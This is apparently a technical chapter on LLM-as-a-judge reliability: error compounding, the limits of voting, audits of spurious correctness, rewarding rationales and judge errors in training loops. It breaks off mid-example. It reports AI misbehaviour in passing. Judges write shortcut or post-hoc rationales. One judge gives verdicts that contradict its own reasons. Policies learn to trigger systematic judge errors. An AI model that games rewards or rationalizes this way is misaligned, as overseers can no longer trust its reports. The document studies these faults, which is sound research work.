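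Compounding may therefore not be the main cause. Lee and colleagues found another in the training data. They filtered rationales much as Zhang and colleagues did, but for the step-by-step judge they kept a rationale only if it matched the label of every step it assessed. Long solutions seldom produced such a rationale, so the filter removed most of these solutions. This left the judge with 94,156 training examples, compared with 171,780 for the whole-answer judge, and the remaining examples were much shorter than the solutions in the test. The judge tended to do worse in subjects where this mismatch in length was larger, with a correlation of −0.63. Errors compound in both explanations, but in this one the compounding affects which rationales pass the filter, before the judge has assessed anything.

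The right choice also depends on what a developer wants to reward. Lee and colleagues score verdicts against the final answer, so a judge that rejects a solution for a wrong step loses points if the answer is right. Step-by-step judges did particularly badly on the 15.3 percent of solutions that had a wrong step but a right answer, and larger judges did worse than smaller ones. Rejecting such a solution is a mistake if a later step corrects the error, but it is what a teacher would want if two errors happened to cancel. Whole-answer judges also take the reasoning into account. Their performance dropped sharply when Lee and colleagues kept the ending of a solution but replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions.

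### How a mistake changes the steps after it

A language model bases each word on all the text before it, including its own. A mistake can therefore do harm in two ways. Later steps may reuse the wrong value, as the cable solution reuses the \$8. The mistake may also make the model more likely to make new ones.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested how a single wrong value affects later steps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model run without its reasoning mode, processed one record at a time and wrote a running count. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one line in the model's history so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a program put the true count in front of every later message, all 20 runs were correct again within two steps. The study covers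 only one model and a trivial task, but it shows that an error can persist even when the model makes no further mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues measured whether mistakes lead to new ones. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. On each turn, they named one word, and the model added its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

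Long conversations are harder for models in any case, so Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of errors. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell steadily, even in larger models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled history with more errors.

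Sinha and colleagues found no such effect in Qwen3 models running in reasoning mode, where the models write a long chain of thought before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. They give two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern. Or the models may be protected because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts afresh. Such deletion wouldn't protect a judge within a single rationale, because everything the judge has written so far stays in view.

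In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems, each with a complete but wrong draft solution by another model, and told them to verify the draft before solving the problem. They used only problems that strong open models solved some of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 (13 problems) and HMMT 2025 (21 problems), with 16 attempts at each problem.

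| Model | AIME 2025, no draft | AIME 2025, one wrong draft | HMMT 2025, no draft | HMMT 2025, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, and GPT-5 lost almost none on two other problem sets, but the open models lost a great deal. Qwen3-32B appears in both experiments, and its reasoning mode protected it from a history of wrong sums but not from a wrong solution. A wrong solution gives the model an approach to follow, whereas a wrong sum gives it only a number, which it can recompute.

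Cheng and colleagues found direct evidence that models follow the approach of a wrong draft they have read. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24, and each attempt can be drawn as a tree. Attempts made after reading a wrong draft had trees closer to the draft's than attempts made without one. Telling the model that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect, and some models were still affected when they recognized the draft was wrong themselves. GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy even when it had correctly declared the draft incorrect, while models from Nvidia's Nemotron family recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft.

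A model's own abandoned ideas have the same effect. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) examined the chains of thought of ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. They had another model draw each chain as a graph and mark the abandoned branches. Among chains for the same question, those with a larger share of abandoned steps were less often right, for every model and in both fields. To test whether this was only because a struggling model both backtracks more and fails more, they cut the abandoned branches out of chains that had gone wrong and let the model continue. Accuracy rose substantially.

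This weakens the calculation that gave 92 percent, which assumed that a repaired error leaves no trace. If the discarded reasoning stays in the text, catching an error restores only some of the lost accuracy. Asking for more checking does not reliably help either. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total at every turn, the Gemma models improved at first and then ran out of room for text. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Removing old turns from view worked better, but only because updating a running total requires nothing older than the previous one.

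A judge is especially exposed to this problem because it always has a candidate solution in its context, and that solution is often wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested models that solve problems, so their percentages don't carry over to verdicts. But a judge checking the cable solution has to work out the bundle price with "\$10 × 80% = \$8" in its context, and the experiment with drafts suggests that this makes the judge more likely to get \$8.

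### What voting repairs

The usual remedy for faulty rationales is to sample many and combine their verdicts, as Zhang and colleagues do by averaging over 32. Each rationale is generated separately, so an error in one can't influence the others.

Independent attempts clearly work better than repeated revision. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B solve problems by repeatedly revising its previous attempt, and its accuracy gradually declined. Accuracy rose steadily when the model solved each problem from scratch many times and they took the most common answer. An engineer with time for ten rationales should therefore probably sample them separately rather than ask the judge to revise its first one nine times.

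How much voting helps depends on how the errors are distributed across candidates. Suppose that on 80 percent of candidates, each of a judge's votes is right 85 percent of the time. On the other 20 percent, something misleads the judge, and each vote is right only 20 percent of the time. A single vote is then right in 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 72 percent of cases. The table shows what happens with more votes.

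| Votes | Right on the 80 percent | Right on the 20 percent | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 | 20.0 | 72.0 |
| 3 | 93.9 | 10.4 | 77.2 |
| 5 | 97.3 | 5.8 | 79.0 |
| 9 | 99.4 | 2.0 | 79.9 |
| 33 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |

Nine votes give nearly all of the gain, and accuracy never exceeds 80 percent, however many votes are taken. Voting adds 12 points by removing scattered errors on the 80 percent of candidates that the judge usually gets right. It loses 4 points on the other 20 percent, where a single vote was occasionally right by luck but the majority is wrong, for a net gain of eight points. The wrong candidates in that 20 percent are the judge's blind spot, and more votes will not stop it from accepting them.

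Averaging probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues do, has the same limit. If $\mu$ is the average score the judge would give a candidate over infinitely many rationales, $r^*$ the score it should give, and $v$ the variance between rationales, then the expected squared error after $K$ rationales is

$$(\mu - r^*)^2 + \frac{v}{K}$$

More rationales shrink the second term but do not change the first. The wrong solution to the line problem scored 0.438 over 32 rationales. Another thousand would bring the score closer to $\mu$, which may be above or below 0.5.

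The size of the majority is a poor indicator of whether the verdict is right. In the example, about 28 of 33 votes are right on a typical easier candidate, and about 26 of 33 are wrong on one that misleads the judge. A verdict with a majority of 27 to 6 is 79 percent likely to be right, slightly less than the average for all verdicts.

More votes can even lower accuracy. If each vote on the misleading candidates is right 45 percent of the time instead of 20, overall accuracy rises from 77 percent with one vote to 87 percent with nine, then falls to 86 percent with 33 and approaches 80 percent as more votes are added. This happens because accuracy on the easier candidates quickly reaches its ceiling, while accuracy on the misleading ones slowly declines. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in real systems that vote among a small number of possible answers.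 It finds that more votes raise accuracy on easy questions and lower it on difficult ones, and that a small sample of questions is enough to estimate the best number of votes.

Voting on the final verdict can make a step-by-step judge reject more correct solutions. If the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of valid steps, a single pass accepts a flawless 40-step solution 45 percent of the time. Because this is less than half, a majority vote over 33 passes accepts it only about 26 percent of the time, and more passes lower the figure further. The false alarms fall on different steps in each pass, but they all lead to the same wrong verdict. Voting on each step separately avoids this by removing most false alarms before they affect the verdict. Three votes per step reduce the false alarm rate from 2 to about 0.12 percent, and the judge then rejects only 5 percent of flawless 40-step solutions.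 The improvement depends on the false alarms being scattered, since voting can't remove an objection that the judge raises to the same valid but unusual step every time.

The percentages in these examples are invented, and the share of misleading candidates will differ from judge to judge. Some of the evidence above suggests that it can be large. Zhu and colleagues cut failed solutions back to the last segment before the error and had the model continue from there several times. In a little over 20 percent of cases, at least one new attempt reached the right answer. In the rest, every attempt failed, even though the text up to that point contained no fatal error. Their model was small and its problems were hard, but the result suggests that many failures would recur on a second try.

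Another reason to expect a judge's rationales to share errors is that they all respond to the same candidate, even though they don't influence each other. If a wrong step in the candidate makes one rationale more likely to repeat the mistake, it makes the other 31 more likely to repeat it too.

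## Measuring and penalizing unsound reasons behind right verdicts

Voting combines verdicts, so it can't show whether the reasons behind them are sound. To find out, an engineer has to examine the rationales, including those that led to the right verdict. Accuracy figures count those rationales as successes, and the verdict filter keeps them for training. Reaching the right verdict through an unsound or irrelevant rationale is called spurious correctness.

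### Auditing a judge's rationales

The usual audit compares each rationale with a reference, which states the reasons that justify the label. It has four steps.

1. Collect reference reasons for a set of labeled pairs, from human reviewers if possible.
2. Run the judge on the pairs and keep the cases in which its verdict matches the label.
3. Compare the rationale in each of these cases with the reference, and mark whether it contains the reason that decided the comparison.
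4. Report the share of right verdicts whose rationale fails.

With 200 right verdicts and a share near 40 percent, sampling error alone is about 7 percentage points in either direction.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, turn this audit into two measures. For pair $i$, let $l_i$ be the label, $\hat{l}_i$ the judge's verdict, and $m_i$ a mark that is 1 if the rationale agrees with the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Spurious correctness is then

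$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i \text{ and } m_i = 0]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i]}$$

and the fidelity score is the share of all $N$ pairs for which both the verdict and the rationale pass:

$$\text{F-Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i \text{ and } m_i = 1]$$

The fidelity score equals label accuracy multiplied by one minus spurious correctness. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, chose the right answer for 74.1 percent of pairs in HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written comments. Its rationale failed in 40.0 percent of those cases, so its fidelity score is 44.5 percent.

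Lai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and includes a few suggestions, while the other is a lecture about the amygdala. The judge rightly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because that answer uses bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use a finer measure called rationale consistency. They had GPT-5 split the reviewers' comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into separate points, between three and seven per pair. The judge lists its own reasons, and a grader model scores how well each one matches each human point, from 0 to 1. If $R_h^{(k)}$ is the set of human points for pair $k$ and $s_{ij}$ is the match between human point $i$ and the judge's reason $j$, then

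$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|R_h^{(k)}|}\, \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}^{(k)}$$

Here $\pi$ is a pairing that uses each human point and each reason at most once, so one vague reason can't count as a match for several points.

In their main example, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, built around playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Human experts preferred answer B and made four points:

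- Answer A never names the product.
- Answer A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
- Answer A breaks the limit of 100 characters.
- Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose B. Among its reasons, o3 noted that A breaks the limit and omits the name, and that B leaves out the wording about playing in advance. It matched three of the four points and scored 75 percent. o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and its heading "Under 100 Characters". It matched none of the four points and scored zero. Counting the characters would have shown that A breaks the limit, because its first advertisement has 119 with its hashtags. Instead, o3-mini relied on B's own claim to be short enough. If A had carried the same heading, this reason would have favored A just as much.

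Wang, Liu and colleagues call such cases "deceptive alignment", a term that normally refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue different goals later. A model can prefer emoji and headings without having such a plan.

### What a match with the reference shows

Lai and colleagues audited 14 existing judges, along with the models they trained themselves. These are some of their results on HelpSteer3, in percent.

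| Judge | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning mode | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning mode | 79.9 | 12.5 | 69.9 |
| RM-R1, 32B (Qwen version) | 75.1 | 32.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |

Label accuracy varies by less than 6 points, but spurious correctness varies by more than 53. RRM-32B, a version of the Reward Reasoning Model, was trained specifically as a judge, yet its rationales failed most often. Lai and colleagues also report that reasoning modes reduce spurious correctness. This holds for GPT-5, Claude and a small Qwen model, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 24.9 to 29.5 percent.

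Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, graded every rationale against them, and was also one of the models tested, so its 5.6 percent is not an independent result. The score mainly shows that the model gives similar reasons on different occasions. It wrote the HelpSteer3 references from human comments, but for RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference it had only the label and had to justify it. If it found no important difference between the answers, its instructions were to explain how minor factors supported the label. The references for these two benchmarks therefore have the same weakness as training rationales written to fit a label.

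The grader can also make mistakes. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's marks with human marks on 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales and found an F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines the share of the grader's positive marks that are right with the share of true positives it finds. The agreement is good, but the sample is small and comes from one judge. Grading errors matter most when the true rate is low. If a grader wrongly fails 10 percent of sound rationales and wrongly passes 10 percent of unsound ones, a true rate of 40 percent appears as 42, while a true rate of 5 percent appears as 14. *C2-Faith* (2026) also found that language models systematically overrate the completeness of reasoning with missing steps.

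Wang, Liu and colleagues avoid some of these problems because their references come from people. When they replaced their grader, Qwen3 Plus, with DeepSeek-R1, the two sets of scores agreed closely ($R^2 = 0.983$). Gemini 3 Pro is again among the best judges on their measure, so its high rank doesn't depend on grading itself. But the best of the 19 models reached a consistency of only about 0.4. This is compatible with Lai and colleagues' result because a rationale can include the deciding reason, which is enough on their measure, and still miss most of what the reviewers wrote.

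Neither measure tests soundness directly. A judge that argued that hashtags suit a social media advertisement would lose credit because the reviewers disagreed. Rationale consistency also does not penalize false statements, so a judge that lists all four human points and invents a fifth still scores 100 percent.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can justify the same preference. They respond that strong models seldom fail the comparison, which suggests that the deciding reason is usually clear. GPT-5's 11.7 percent gives this some support because GPT-5 and Gemini come from different companies. The argument is weaker for open-ended requests, where two language models may agree on a plausible reason that the human reviewer didn't have in mind. A failed match is best treated as a sign that a rationale needs a closer look.

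### Effects on the policy

Lai and colleagues then used different judges to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with one from another model. The policy received a reward of +1 if the judge chose its answer and −1 otherwise, with a penalty for excessive length.

The most striking comparison is between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose label accuracies differ by less than one point on all three benchmarks. RRM-32B's spurious correctness is much higher, at 59.0 percent against 40.0 percent on HelpSteer3 and 62.4 percent against 36.9 percent on PPE-Preference. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, code and general requests, while the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the collapse.

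This comparison covers only one pair of judges, which also differ in size and training, so the collapse may have other causes. Lai and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern across judges. On HelpSteer3, the average performance of the trained policies correlated at 0.947 with the judges' fidelity scores and only 0.366 with their label accuracy.

These figures appear to come from seven judges. Lai and colleagues report full policy results for only six, but adding RRM-32B with a policy average of about 54.8 reproduces both correlations. The next table shows both correlations recalculated for those six judges.

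| Benchmark | Label accuracy, reported | Fidelity, reported | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity remains a better predictor than accuracy on every benchmark, but most of the difference comes from a single judge, and the other six are versions of two base models. This sample is too narrow to show that fidelity is generally the better guide, though it justifies measuring both.

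One of the six also goes against the pattern. Further training Qwen3-14B as a judge, with reward only for the verdict, lowered its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5 to 40.1 percent, but the policy trained with it averaged 59.4, slightly higher than the 59.1 with the original judge.

### How outcome-only training changes the reasons

A judge trained only on verdicts can use any reasoning that leads to the right one. Lai and colleagues tested the effect of this training on Qwen3 models of two sizes. The table shows spurious correctness in percent. The "verdict and reasons" rows show results for their method, R-Align, described below.

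| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 |
| 8B, verdict and reasons | 34.6 | 21.7 | 34.9 |
| 14B, before training | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |
| 14B, verdict and reasons | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 |

Outcome-only training made the larger judge's rationales clearly worse on all three benchmarks, even though its label accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1 to 75.5 percent. The smaller judge hardly changed, and Lai and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two judges ended up at similar levels, so the larger one may have lost an advantage that the smaller one never had.

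The larger judge's result is consistent with it having learned shortcuts, which make unsound rationales lead to the right verdict more often. Suppose that sound rationales lead to the right verdict 95 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, and that a match with the reference means a rationale is sound. The HelpSteer3 figures then imply that unsound rationales led to the right verdict 56 percent of the time before training and 61 percent after.

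Wang, Liu and colleagues found a similar decline with human references. Outcome-only training reduced rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing, which the judge hadn't trained on. On HelpSteer3, this means the judge recovered about 0.9 of an average of 4.4 human points per pair, down from about 1.1.

The kind of reasons the judge gave changed more. Before training, most of its reasons cited something specific, such as the location of an error. Afterwards, more of them were general statements, such as that the code has a logical error or that one answer is more detailed. The share of reasons that praise one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge often picks the winner first and then praises it. They propose that this happens because careful checking takes effort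 and adds little to the reward when superficial cues predict the label almost as well.

A model, DeepSeek-R1, classified these flaws, so the exact percentages depend on how it interpreted each category. But a rise from 18 to 62 percent is too large to dismiss as grading noise. During that rise, the judge received nearly the same verdict reward as a judge also trained on reasons, so the usual training curves would not have revealed the rise.

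### Rewarding the reasons along with the verdict

The obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on the rationale as well as the verdict. In R-Align, the judge earns 1 if its verdict is right and a grader finds that its rationale matches the reference. Otherwise it earns 0, even if the verdict is right. In mathematics, DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a similar grader, called a meta-verifier, to penalize the judge for reporting errors that don't exist.

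Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}, \qquad R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{1}(k)$$

The outcome reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In the rationale reward, $\mathbb{1}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. The rationale reward is therefore higher when the matching reasons come earlier. If there are four human points and the judge matches two of them with its first and third reasons, the reward is $(1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. If it matches them with its fourth and fifth reasons instead, the reward is $(1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16$.

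The reward has to score the verdict as well as the rationale. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the rationale, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because the reward did not depend on whether the two agreed.

The combined reward raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.25 to 0.37 and nearly eliminated one-sided praise, which fell to 0.05 percent. On creative writing, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, although this is still well above the 0.17 that resulted from outcome-only training. Most of the improvement seems limited to material like the training data. After training with the combined reward, 98.7 percent of the reasons cited specific evidence, but that doesn't establish that the evidence was correct.

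The combined reward also made verdicts more accurate. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the 30-billion-parameter judge of Wang, Liu and colleagues scored 82.0 percent with the combined reward and 75.7 percent with outcome-only training. Their 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1 and 70.0 percent, respectively.

The better reasons may not have caused this improvement. An outcome-only judge learns only from labels showing which answer won. A judge trained with the combined reward also learns from human comments about specific errors, so it receives far more information about each pair. A fair test of whether soundness itself matters would have to give both judges the same information. The distinction makes little practical difference to a developer who already has the comments.

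Policies also benefited from the combined-reward judge, but less evenly. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained policies with both judges and tested them on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of demanding user requests. In creative writing, the policy trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1 percent, and the other policy scored 62.0 percent. On the remaining hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals.

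In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the combined reward raised the policy's average score on eight benchmarks from 57.6 to 59.7 with the smaller judge and from 59.4 to 61.7 with the larger one. Some of the largest gains were on WildBench and Arena Hard v2, which are graded by a language model, so part of the improvement may reflect preferences shared by the judge and the grader. But with the smaller judge, the policy also gained almost 6 points on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, which has fixed answers. The same policy lost 3.4 points on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and ended below its score before any training.

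Obtaining reference reasons remains the main cost. Wang, Liu and colleagues depend on human comments and conclude that models are not yet reliable substitutes for them. Lai and colleagues used Gemini's references for most of their training data, but had GPT-OSS-120B grade the rationales during training because Gemini was too expensive. GPT-OSS-120B had failed the audit in 37.9 percent of its own right verdicts, yet its marks on HelpSteer3 rationales agreed with Gemini's at an F1 of 0.84. Comparing a rationale with a reference is evidently easier than finding the right reason without one.

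### Scoring a rationale without a reference

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to do without references. Their method, DeCert, treats the rationale as an argument and uses language models to check three properties.

- Soundness is high if the statements about the two answers are true and the conclusions follow from them. A conclusion can score no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
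- Coverage is high if the rationale addresses the important differences between the answers. A separate model lists up to six of these without seeing the rationale.
- Decision support is high if the comparisons in the rationale are enough to justify the verdict, even if every criterion it leaves out favors the other answer.

The overall score is the geometric mean

$$Q = \left(S_{\text{sound}} \cdot S_{\text{cover}} \cdot S_{\text{decide}}\right)^{1/3}$$

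so a zero on any property makes the whole score zero.

In one of their examples, the problem is to find how many hours light takes to travel $7.15 \times 10^{12}$ meters. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 instead of multiplying and gets about five minutes. The same model generated two rationales, both favoring A. The first identifies the conversion error and scores 0.944 for soundness and 1 for both coverage and decision support, or 0.98 overall. The second describes the five-minute result as "factually correct" and favors A mainly because it uses the usual simplification of the speed of light. It scores 0.232 for soundness, 0.5 for coverage and 1 for decision support, or 0.49 overall.

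Decision support gives odd results when one fault is enough to decide the verdict. For science questions, Sun and colleagues assign correctness a weight of 0.40 and three other criteria a total of 0.60. A rationale that shows only that B is wrong has a margin of $0.40 - 0.60 = -0.20$, which the method converts to a score of $(1 - 0.20)/2 = 0.40$. Yet an answer off by a factor of about 77 needs no further discussion. The formula gives higher scores to rationales that comment on every criterion.

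Sun and colleagues tested the checks by planting faults in 2,000 judgments. The overall score fell noticeably for 89.5 percent of rationales with invented evidence and 92.0 percent of those with a reversed verdict, but for only 67.4 percent of those missing a key issue. It also fell for 16.5 percent of rationales after they added a true point in favor of the losing answer. Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones.

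Coverage is the weakest part. GPT-4o-mini, the model that lists the important differences, agreed poorly with human reviewers (F1 of about 0.29), and GPT-4o reached only 0.33. A rationale can therefore lose credit for ignoring an issue that no reviewer raised, or gain credit despite missing the issue that mattered.

The scores were still useful for training. Sun and colleagues sampled several judgments per pair of answers. When all the verdicts were right, they used direct preference optimization to train the judge to prefer the highest-scoring rationale to the lowest-scoring one. When verdicts differed, they always ranked judgments with the right verdict above those with the wrong one. The method therefore still needs labels for the right verdicts, but not reference reasons. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge trained this way reached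 67.0 percent accuracy, compared with 63.3 percent after outcome-only training on the same data. A Qwen judge of the same size reached 76.2 percent, compared with 73.5 percent.

The rationales improved on a measure that the training didn't use. A version of Wang, Liu and colleagues' human-reference score rose from 0.21 to 0.26, and the share of conclusions that didn't follow from their premises fell from 21.5 to 3.3 percent. About a quarter of the reasons were still claims that one answer was more correct, with no evidence cited.

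### Which errors count

All these methods depend on people being able to agree on what makes reasoning unsound. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each used numbered steps to solve 79 physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists and language models then looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements.

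Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16 percent) contained an error, but only two of the errors undermined the argument for the answer. Eight occurred in approaches that the model abandoned or corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the result. The share of right answers with unsound reasoning is therefore 16 percent if any error counts, or about 1 percent if only errors that undermine the argument count. Anyone who audits a judge faces a similar choice, since a rationale can contain a false remark and still give a good reason for its verdict.

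Even experts had difficulty locating the errors. In a pilot with six annotators and 18 solutions, two annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on the exact step. In the main study, the physicists and the language models named the same step in 51 percent of the cases where both named one, compared with the 15 percent expected from guessing. An audit will thus be more reliable if it checks only whether a rationale is faulty, not where.

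The rates in *R-Align* are much higher, as expected with only two possible verdicts, but a mismatch with a reference is not the same as a false step.

Yeadon and colleagues also found that graders rely heavily on a solution's final answer. They had eight models look for errors in solutions, with and without the correct answer. When a solution's final answer was wrong, models given the correct answer detected the fault 30 percentage points more often. When the final answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, having the correct answer didn't improve detection and may have reduced it. In another test, seven of the models received a solution's own wrong answer labeled as correct, and they flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than when they received the true answer.

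This is a concern for audits of right verdicts, because every rationale in them reaches the same conclusion as its reference. A grader may pass some unsound rationales for that reason alone, which would make spurious correctness look rarer than it is. Withholding the label from the grader would reduce the risk, but a reference that argues for one answer reveals the label anyway.

### Whether the rationale causes the verdict

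An audit can show that a rationale is sound without showing that the judge reached its verdict through that reasoning. The judge may have chosen the verdict before writing anything and then produced a justification for it.

There is direct evidence that language models can settle on an answer before writing the reasoning for it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a simple probe can often read a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model writes its reasoning. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe identifies makes the model change its answer. The written reasoning then supports the new answer with false premises, conclusions that don't follow, or both. These experiments concern language models in general. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a causal framework for studying the problem in judges, which it calls rationalization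 bias.

The failed experiment of Wang, Liu and colleagues also shows that good reasons don't guarantee a verdict based on them. Their judge learned to write reasons that matched the human ones, but then gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

Sun and colleagues made small edits that changed an important fact in one of the two answers, then checked whether the rationale changed too. Their Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9 percent of cases after training, up from 64.5 percent before. This shows that the rationale responds to the answers. It does not show whether the verdict depends on the rationale, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that it does. A developer could test this by replacing a reason in the rationale with its opposite, letting the judge continue from there, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

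Removing the rationale altogether is a cruder test. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that write a rationale before the verdict with the same judges giving only a verdict. On easy comparisons, most judges were less consistent without the rationale. On hard ones, the consistency of Qwen3-30B, one of the weaker judges, worsened by 52 percent, while strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed about as consistent or improved slightly. Writing the rationale therefore affects the verdicts of some judges far more than others. Better rationales are most likely to improve verdicts in judges that depend on them, whereas a judge that does equally well without a rationale could learn to write better ones and keep making the same mistakes.

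## What happens when the verdicts train a model round after round

Wrong verdicts do more harm in training when the policy can learn to trigger them. Accepting one wrong answer in ten at random slows the policy down, while a judge that always accepts the same kind of wrong answer rewards the policy for writing more of them.

### Random and systematic errors

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty reward signals, calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if the probability also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. The policy controls such properties, so it can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

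The effect of random errors is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share $p$ of the policy's answers is right, and that the judge accepts right answers with probability $a_R$ and wrong ones with probability $a_W$. Reinforcement learning usually compares each reward with the average, so a right answer's expected advantage is

$$a_R - \big(p\,a_R + (1-p)\,a_W\big) = (1-p)(a_R - a_W)$$

With a perfect judge, the difference $J = a_R - a_W$ is 1. Random errors make $J$ smaller, which weakens the training signal without changing its direction. A judge that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.7, so the policy needs about 1.4 times as many steps to learn the same amount.

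*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out the effect over a whole training run. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. At zero the verdicts carry no information, and below zero wrong answers take over. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero, but they used artificial errors added to the rewards at chosen rates. A real judge's errors follow patterns and tend to go in one direction. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), language models used as judges give too much credit to wrong solutions, whereas rule-based checkers tend to reject correct ones.

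### A ten-round example

This example uses invented numbers to show how a systematic error affects a self-improvement loop. At the start, 70 percent of the policy's answers are right, 20 percent contain errors the judge usually detects, and 10 percent contain errors in its blind spot. The judge accepts 90 percent of the right answers, 20 percent of those with detectable errors, and 95 percent of those with blind-spot errors. In each round, the policy writes many answers, the judge filters them, and the next policy reproduces the mix of answers that passed.

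If $p_k$ is the share of answers of kind $k$ and $a_k$ is how often the judge accepts them, the share in the next round is

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k\,a_k}{\sum_j p_j\,a_j}$$

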